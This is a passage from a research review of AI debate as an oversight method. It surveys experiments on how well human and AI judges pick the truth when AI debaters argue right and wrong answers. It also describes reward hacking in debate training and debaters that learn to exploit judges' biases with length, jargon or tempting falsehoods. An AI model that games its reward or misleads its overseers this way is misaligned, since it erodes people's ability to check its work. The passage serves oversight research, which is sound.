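Both debaters can repeat themselves, but debates often have a word limit, and a ten-word falsehood can be repeated more times within it than a hundred-word proof. Any advantage this gives the falsehood should be modest, because each repetition adds less to belief than the one before. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that believing repeated claims more makes people more accurate when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. But a debater assigned a false answer will repeat it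 regardless, so the repetition isn't evidence that the answer is true, and a judge has good reason to ignore it.

Seeing the answers side by side could increase the effect of processing fluency, as mixing old and new statements increases the effect of repetition. Aktepe and Heck's null results for colour contrast make this less certain.

Debaters also answer each other, which the formula leaves out. A successful rebuttal weakens one side and strengthens the other, so the judge's impressions of the two sides are no longer independent. If the noise in one impression were the exact opposite of the noise in the other, the √2 in the formula would become 2, and accuracy at e = 1 would be 62% instead of 67%. Accuracy would move closer to 50%, but the same side would still be favoured.

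Rebuttals matter more for their effect on e and f. The honest debater can explain why the tempting answer is tempting, and her opponent can cast doubt on a correct step. In ordinary group discussions of the problem about Paul and Linda, all 11 groups in which somebody had found the right answer adopted it. But the members who were wrong could admit it, whereas a debater usually can't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reproduces instructions for each AI debater to answer criticism over three rounds and never concede.

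### The honest debater can be simple too

A complex truth doesn't always need a complex argument, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The honest debater only has to help the judge check. In another experiment, Trouche and colleagues gave students correct and incorrect arguments of about equal length for the three CRT problems, including the bat and ball. The argument for 5 cents was just that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat differ by a dollar and add up to $1.10. In 18 of 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer switched after reading the correct argument.

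The same is true of the disease test. The honest debater could say in one sentence that most people who test positive are healthy, because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. This gives the judge a reason to doubt the 99% figure before she sees any arithmetic.

An argument can also be too short. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) gave people who had answered the Paul and Linda problem incorrectly either a complete argument or an incomplete one, such as a bare statement that Linda's marital status doesn't matter. Complete arguments persuaded 50% of them and incomplete ones 22%. Participants in earlier experiments had written the arguments, so the incomplete ones may also have been less clear. Still, the result suggests that cutting a necessary step makes an argument less persuasive overall, because the lost evidence matters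 more than the gain in ease.

The honest debater's disadvantage is therefore the difficulty that remains after she has made her case as simple as she can without making it false or leaving out a necessary step. In the bat-and-ball problem, almost none remains. But suppose a drug is safe for most patients, and dangerous at the full dose but safe at half the dose for those with kidney disease. The short claims "the drug is safe" and "the drug is dangerous" are both wrong. If the honest debater drops the exceptions, her opponent can truthfully point them out and make her look careless or dishonest.

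### Three predictions that an experiment could refute

**Judges will be less accurate when the false answer is the intuitive one.** To test this, researchers could have other people rate how plausible each answer sounds before any debate, then compare judges' accuracy on questions where the truth sounds better with their accuracy where the falsehood does. The evidence would have to be equally easy to check in both sets. With e = 1 and an ease advantage of 0.37 for whichever answer sounds better, judges should be right 83% of the time in the first set and 67% in the second. About 110 independent verdicts on each set would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the advantage is only 0.10, it would take about 1,500 verdicts on each set, so a small study that found no difference wouldn't refute the prediction. A large study would refute it if judges did equally well on both sets,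 or better when the falsehood sounded more plausible.

**Making the two answers equally easy to follow will help most when the evidence is hard to check.** In the model, removing an ease advantage of 0.37 raises accuracy by about 10 points when e = 0.3 but by less than 2 when e = 3. The experiment would need some questions that judges can settle almost at a glance, because the gains between e = 0.3 and e = 1 are too similar to tell apart. The model would be wrong if judges benefited as much on those questions as on the hard ones.

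**Shortening the honest debater's case will help until it removes a step the judge needs, after which it will hurt.** An experiment could give judges long, short and incomplete versions of the same honest case against an unchanged opponent. If the incomplete version won most often, ease would matter more than the model allows. If the long version won more often than the short but complete one, judges would be rewarding elaboration, and f would be negative.

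## How accurately people judge AI debates

Since 2022, researchers have asked people to judge debates in which one side defends a right answer and the other a wrong one. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy has ranged from under 60% to 88%, and has been highest where debaters could quote evidence that the judge knew to be genuine.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

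The first experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions, mostly about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to pick out supporting passages. The wrong answers had either fooled hurried readers or been named the best distractor by careful readers. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story. They were more accurate when they saw the selected passages, but adding the arguments didn't help further. The writers hadn't responded to each other's arguments, so the group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges still did about as well without any arguments.

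Debate worked better when judges couldn't read the story and relied on what the debaters chose to quote. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Software marked real quotations, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer, right or wrong (p = 0.04 for the difference).

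When the language model GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no detectable advantage. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it was a consultant defending a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it was a consultant defending a right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that AI debates clearly helped people choose the right answer. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions and another model picked the most persuasive. The 21 judges, who had first passed a selection test, were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question and answers. People who can read the whole story get at least 89% of such questions right, so the judges were nearly as accurate after a debate. Khan and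 colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words, which kept either side from winning by writing more.

These experiments differ from the 2022 ones in several ways, including the quotations, the time limits and the selection of judges, so it isn't clear which difference made debate work. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the New York University researchers says that the good results with human judges came from a single kind of task.

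The stories were also fictional, so judges had no reason to favour either answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. This removed most of the pull of a tempting first answer, though some of that pull returned during the debate. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 24 mistaken verdicts in debates between people and often found more than one cause for a mistake. In 29% of them, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

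### Non-programmers judging computer code

Hiding a story from the judge creates a gap in information, but advanced AI systems might also understand things that a judge couldn't follow even with all the information. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to create this gap in understanding. Five people who couldn't program saw a short piece of code and two possible outputs, and decided which was right with help from AI debaters or a consultant. They judged 10 debates and 10 consultancies in each of two pilots, the second with harder code.

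| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot (GPT-4-Turbo) | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Second pilot (Claude 3 Opus) | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

The researchers don't count this result against debate. Judges were right after nearly every consultancy, so the consultants weren't lying convincingly, and without a convincing liar the experiment can't show whether an opponent helps. One consultant, for example, defended a wrong output by appealing to the "abstract" logic of the code. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong answer if its instructions hinted at deception, and on the harder code the honest side made mistakes too. After these problems, the researchers dropped the project.

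Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same piece of code. It looks like a routine for writing a number in another base, but as printed it subtracts where such a routine should divide. For 8 in base 3, it therefore returns 222 instead of the correct conversion, 22, and these were the two options. If the researchers scored the question by what the printed code does, both judges picked a simple wrong answer over a correct one that takes three steps to work out. Two verdicts are too few to prove anything, but no other question in the published pilots fits the pattern so closely.

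### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a subject on which people do have opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Judges gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

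| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, and the sceptics' gap could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. The larger gap for mainstream judges therefore seems to reflect the effect of consultancy, although Rahman and colleagues say that debate helped these judges most. A direct test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy depended on prior belief was not significant (p = 0.13).

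Judges were also more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy at every level of initial confidence. Among those who began less than 40% confident, 76.7% were right after a debate and 56.4% after a consultancy. Among those who began at least 70% confident, the figures were 70.7% and 63.4%.

In October 2026, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues published a larger set of experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, of up to 100 words per turn. About half the judges held a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft. Each person saw only one debate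 or consultancy. The p-values in the table are adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| What judges did | Number | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
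| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote of three judges | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The 16-point gain in the first row is the main result, but it probably overstates the benefit. Those 92 judges happened to start well below 50%, so more of them had a mistake to correct. Their final accuracy could be off by about 10 points either way, so it isn't reliably better than guessing. The judges who later took part in discussions had read the same kind of debate and answered before talking to anyone, so we can include those answers too. Across all three groups, accuracy among 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points.

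Discussion barely changed people's accuracy, which fell from 63.0% to 62.2% after they talked to each other and rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after they talked to AI models. Their confidence, however, kept rising.

Voting did better, although Carro and colleagues didn't test it in a separate experiment. They grouped individual judges of the same debate into threes afterwards and counted their votes. If three judges are independent and each is right 58.6% of the time, their majority should be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate observed. Weighting votes by confidence, so that one judge who is 90% confident can outvote two who are 40% confident, gave 65.3% accuracy. That is only two more correct groups out of 72, so there is little evidence that weighting improves on a plain majority.

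### Keeping right judges right

An average can't tell us whether debate rescues judges who start out wrong or protects those who start out right. For a simple falsehood, the first matters more, since many judges will believe it before the debate begins. Both teams published enough detail to calculate the two rates:

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
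| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (all 324 judges) | 35% (58 of 167) | 16% (25 of 157) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

In both studies, debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from misleading fewer of the judges who were already right. A lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer can talk a judge out of the right one, and an opponent makes that harder. But a judge who starts with the wrong answer is more likely than not to keep it.

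Judges with strong convictions were corrected even less often. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate corrected 33% of judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, and consultancy corrected 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate corrected 62% of wrong judges with low confidence. Carro and colleagues' main debate group shows a similar limit when split by prior belief. Judges with a false general belief went from 20.0% right to 44.4%, and those with a true one went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, and the judges with a false belief were still wrong more often than right.

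The correction rates are close to the 42% for the reasoning problem about Paul and Linda. But nobody gave up the right answer to that problem, while about one in six did in these debates. People judging claims about fusion reactors have no proof to follow and mostly have to take somebody's word, so debaters can talk them out of a right answer as well as a wrong one.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which studied conversations rather than debates, reports that AI systems arguing for a falsehood were relatively less successful with people who were already confident in the truth. But 45% of the first answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

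### Whether a confident verdict is more reliable

If confident judges were nearly always right, developers could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to more careful review. This requires judges to be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right.

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily:

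Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between a judge's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is considerably worse. Both groups were overconfident, especially above 80% confidence.

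Michael and colleagues' judges were also better calibrated in debates than in consultancies. In debates, they tended to be underconfident when they were less than about 90% sure, and overconfident above that. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested the effect of keeping only confident verdicts. Judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, and 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Only 27.6% of verdicts met the 85% threshold. Confidence was much less informative after a consultancy, where it rose from 57% to 73% on average while accuracy fell.

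Simple false answers should cause confident mistakes in particular, but none of these studies checked whether people's confident mistakes involved false answers that were easier to grasp.

### When the judge knows that the AI is usually right

In most debate experiments, each answer has an equal chance of being right. People who oversee a real AI system will usually know which answer the system would give on its own and that it has usually been right before. They may then look for reasons to agree with it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias.

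Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested overseers in this position. In their first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after talking to a language model. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on three of each person's four questions. People's answers were 71% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time.

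Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This produced no reliable gain overall, but an exploratory analysis found that reading the arguments made people more accurate when the model's preferred answer was wrong. It also made them move less towards that answer. The arguments didn't respond to each other, so the set-up resembles the failed single-turn debates of 2022 more than a full debate. People who read the arguments had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329), probably because they deferred less confidently to a model that is right 75% of the time.

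Recchia and colleagues gave participants the CRT-2, a mostly verbal test of cognitive reflection, and scores on it did not predict accuracy (p = 0.37). Skill with numbers predicted accuracy weakly (r = 0.25), but not in the fuller analyses. This is some of the only evidence on reflection among people overseeing an AI system, and it does not support choosing judges by their CRT scores. But four questions per person give only a noisy measure of judgment, and a reflective person who knows no Lojban has little knowledge to use in judging claims about it.

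The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone would again have scored 75%. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

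### AI judges give a different picture

Irving and colleagues planned for an AI judge to decide most debates in training, but AI judges don't always benefit from debate as people do. They did in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. People gained the same 28 points but finished higher. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate when instructed to imitate the background and beliefs of a particular human judge. They reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without such instructions.

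Carro and colleagues found no such consistent benefit. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing statistical significance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. Elasky and Nakasako likewise found that debate did not meaningfully outperform consultancy for AI judges of coding and reasoning tasks.

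Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues' AI judges had no other source of information about what happened in the hidden stories, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so debate had less to add. If that is right, success with hidden stories is weak evidence that debate will work when a judge has to give up a belief.

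### Nobody has varied the complexity of the truth

Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to match the true one in detail and approximate length. For example, judges had to decide whether a European fusion experiment had produced a record 59 megajoules of energy or had failed to sustain any fusion. Without this matching, judges might have guessed from the wording which statement was true. But because of it, Carro and colleagues didn't test how people judge between a simple falsehood and a complex truth. They describe the task as structurally simple. The questions are hard because few people know the facts, not because the right answer takes many steps to explain.

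The story questions come a little closer, because Michael and colleagues left out those that needed only a sentence or two of context. The honest debater therefore often had to assemble evidence from different parts of the story. But the answers were still short multiple-choice options, and nobody compared questions by how much explanation the right answer required.

No published debate experiment with human judges seems to have varied the complexity of the true answer while keeping the false one the same. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) varied the presentation of the arguments instead. The nearest comparison is in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which used an AI judge and split its questions into easy and hard. The judge's accuracy on easy questions was 82.5% with debate and 73.5% with consultancy. On hard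 questions it was 65.7% with debate and 56.7% with consultancy, so debate's advantage was 9 points in both cases. But a hard question can have a simple answer, and an AI judge may not find the same arguments easy as a person would.

The model of a noisy judge gives a rough idea of how much this omission could matter. Under that model, the 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates means that the truth seemed stronger than the false answer by about 1.7 standard deviations. For Carro and colleagues' 324 judges, who were 58.6% accurate, the difference was about 0.3. Suppose the false answer became easier to process, and this made it seem stronger by 0.37 standard deviations, the average effect of repetition on belief. Accuracy would fall from 88% to 82% in Khan and colleagues' debates, and from 58.6% to 48% in Carro and colleagues'.

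Trained debaters might also be more dangerous than the ones in these experiments with human judges. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments, but none of the AI systems had learned from thousands of verdicts which mistakes people make. The systems also had to defend whichever answer they were given. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater could choose to defend the most tempting wrong answer.

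## What happens when one debater has an advantage in presentation

If judges respond to how a case sounds as well as to the evidence, a debater whose case sounds better should win more often, whether right or wrong. Gefei Liu and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). They found such an effect, but two of the changes that seemed to help a debater also made the case harder to read.

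### Detective stories with altered speeches

Liu and colleagues used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent character whom earlier readers had most suspected, so the false answer was always tempting. Each debater described the facts, made an accusation and gave a rebuttal, without inventing evidence. The judges hadn't read the story.

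The researchers then rewrote only one debater's accusation and rebuttal. The new version either kept returning to one early point, contained logical fallacies, used technical and legal-sounding language, or made a longer case. Sometimes they altered the speeches against the culprit and sometimes those against the innocent suspect, which let them separate the effect of presentation from the effect of being right.

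Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus by correctly naming the culprit. Of the 297 who read an altered debate, 58.6% sided with the debater whose speeches had been altered, which is 8.6 percentage points above the 50% expected if the alterations had no effect (95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2). The published figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the correct side's speeches were altered and about 43% of the time when the incorrect side's were.

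In the choice model, this shift corresponds to an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. We therefore can't use this result to decide whether 0.37 or 0.10 is the better guess for a debate.

The stories were so hard that judges of the unaltered debates were right only 51% of the time, so the evidence gave the truth almost no advantage. The choice model predicts that presentation matters most in that situation.

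Liu and colleagues also screened the altered debates with six AI models before any person read them. They kept a debate only if at least one model's judgement moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and they rewrote the others until they passed. Unscreened alterations might have less effect on people. But training would also select for effective alterations to some extent, because debaters would repeat whatever had won before.

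The results for unaltered debates don't fit neatly with the rest:

| Whose speeches the researchers altered | Judges | Chose the first speaker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker's | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker's | 149 | 49.7% |

Altering the first speaker's case gave no advantage over leaving it alone. If the alterations help whoever uses them, the top figure, for unaltered debates, should fall between the other two. The result may be due to chance, since the top figure could be off by about 10 points, or first speakers may already have won most of the judges they could win. The 8.6-point difference comes from comparing the bottom two rows, each based on twice as many judges as the top row.

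### Whether judges noticed

After giving a verdict, judges reported whether they had noticed biased arguing and on which side. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate identified the altered side, and 11% identified the type of alteration. Of the judges who read unaltered debates, 49% also reported bias, compared with 55% of those who read altered ones.

Judges who identified the altered side chose it less often than other judges (48% against 63%). They may have discounted its arguments. But judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so they may instead have rejected that side first and then been more willing to call it biased. They were no more accurate about the culprit, which makes sense because the altered side was right about half the time, so distrusting its polished arguments would mean rejecting some true ones.

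Experience didn't help either. Judges who knew a lot about detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew little, though the difference was only just significant and the researchers made many such comparisons. Judges who gave either of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

### Longer and more technical cases

Longer speeches and technical language were both estimated to increase support for a case, whereas a simple fluency account predicts that a case will lose support if it becomes harder to process. Longer speeches give the judge more to read and remember, and technical language makes each sentence harder to understand.

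| Alteration | Judges | Shift towards the altered side | 95% interval | Identified the altered side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer case | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| Returning to one early point | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Technical language | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Logical fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |

None of the four shifts was individually significant, so we can't conclude that technical language wins debates. But the intervals include only small penalties, at most about 4 points for technical language and 1 point for length. If difficulty strongly reduced belief, both changes should have lost the debater votes.

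The longer case included a second relevant reason, with facts to support it, so judges who gave it more weight may have been responding to evidence. A debater defending a complex truth could gain in the same way if the rules allow enough words. Technical language is a cleaner test of presentation because it was supposed to add no information. It is harder to read, but the expertise it suggests may have made up for that.

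A defender of the fluency account could answer that the altered speeches may not have felt hard to follow. AI models wrote them, and the researchers used only those that scored well for clarity. Liu and colleagues didn't ask judges how easy each side was to follow. An experiment that asked this could check whether the sides judges found easier also won more often.

The verdicts may have depended more on what a clue suggests at first sight than on how easily the speeches read. In one story, someone steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom. The clue to the thief is that pointed heels leave marks in thick carpet, while the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases. Those who relied on opportunity were right in only 2 of 13, and many of them mentioned the pockets.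 Large pockets immediately suggest a hiding place, whereas the marks matter only once the judge has connected the heels, the carpet and the room. This resembles a contest between a simple falsehood and a slightly more complex truth, but it is only one story, and the judges chose which evidence to rely on.

### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Both gaps are much larger than the effect of the alterations.

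However, the debater who accused the real culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest. The two stories in which that debater spoke first may just have been easier.

One result is weak evidence against that explanation. The six AI models that screened the debates also judged the unaltered versions, and they did better on the stories in which the truth came second (8 of 12 verdicts right, versus 5 of 12). But AI models and people may find different stories hard, and there were only four stories. Having judges read every debate in both orders would settle the question.

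Other research disagrees on whether going first or last is an advantage. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reviews earlier work and reports that most studies of legal judgments found that later evidence counts for more, though some found the opposite. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports an advantage for the first speaker when AI agents debate in turn and reach a majority answer, but those agents take part in the discussion rather than judging it from outside.

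If the speaking order affects judges, randomising it would stop it from favouring either answer over many debates. The order can't be randomised in formats where one system proposes an answer and a critic then attacks it. In those formats, an advantage for the first speaker would make judges accept too many proposed answers, including simple falsehoods.

### What people reward in ordinary AI answers

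Much larger data sets show what people prefer when they compare AI answers outside debates. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes by users who had put a question to two AI systems with web search and picked the answer they liked better. They modelled the chance that one answer beats the other as:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × difference))

Here b measures how strongly a difference between two answers in some feature, measured in standard deviations, goes with winning. For length, b was 0.334, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 58% of the time. On simple factual questions, b for length was only 0.156, which gives about 54%.

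Users also preferred answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly (b = 0.273) as citations that supported the claim next to them (b = 0.285). These are correlations, and better AI systems may write longer answers that are also better in other ways. Users were choosing the answer they preferred, which isn't always the one they thought was true.

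In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, December 2025), three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to reward dense answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. One complained that a response was "too brief" although it was clear and complete. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, so the study illustrates the habit but doesn't show how common it is.

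Researchers who compare answers to scientific questions seem harder to impress with extra citations or length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who could look up the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and length made no reliable difference. The researchers did prefer answers that drew on a wider variety of sources, and answers with content that the rival lacked.

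*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but trusted answers with five no more than answers with one. Random citations lowered trust. A debater can probably gain by making a case look substantial, but the gain seems to shrink when judges know the field and can check the sources.

### Training debaters against an AI judge

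None of the debaters in Liu and colleagues' experiment had learned from verdicts. Researchers have studied such learning mainly with AI judges, whose preferences in writing can differ from people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI systems that score answers favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. Hou and colleagues found that some AI judges strongly preferred the longer answer, while researchers judging the same comparisons showed no reliable preference for length.

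In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the judge saw only the solution. With debate, a second copy of the model argued that the solution was wrong, and the two copies split the reward according to the judge's votes. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

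Without debate, the model soon began reward hacking, which means earning high scores without doing the task well. Its rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse. Debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model that trained on the right answers themselves. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

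(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The gain in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop. A similar study by Wells and colleagues, described by Kenton and colleagues, did not find this. In that study, debate training raised accuracy, but reward hacking got worse.

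Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses unless the rules prevent it. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and rebuttals kept the training stable. They also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors, even when a fuller explanation might have helped the judge.

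How much a word limit hurts an honest debater depends on how briefly they can explain the truth. The case for 9% in the disease test takes fewer than 40 words, so it would fit within even the tightest limit. But suppose the twelfth step of a proof fails because it relies on a condition that the proof's author dropped without comment in the third step. The critic has to explain both steps and how they connect, while the author can reply in one sentence that the twelfth step is standard. The same limit for both debaters can therefore be harder on the one who has to explain a complex truth. Kenton and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened, and they set no word limit on the solutions, so a correct solution could be as long as it needed to be.

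They also tested whether a critic that learns from the right answers can persuade the judge of them. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to persuasion for the critic to learn from. A debater may know the truth and still be unable to convince the judge, even in mathematics, where answers are definite.

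### Turning a complex truth into a small check

An honest debater doesn't always have to explain everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge decide whether a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic problem is right. It compared debate with a consultancy in which the model defended an answer it chose. The table gives the gain in a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, and how often judges who reached the correct verdict had worked something out for themselves.

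| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

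Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objection. Because both conditions were missing in the same two pairs, these five pairs can't show which one matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

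Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The critic's opening statement produced all of the improvement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped, but only when they weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning at length.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account by the same three researchers, includes an example of a critic making a complex truth easy to check. A program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. The program accepted any total of at least n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. The critic explained the lower bound and gave a case that breaks the program. With three points, the program accepts a total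 of 3, but the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program. Because a single failure was enough to reject it, the judge didn't have to understand every part of the program.

In another debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge could have checked this by following a few lines of code. Instead, the judge wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for that case, which the code did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.
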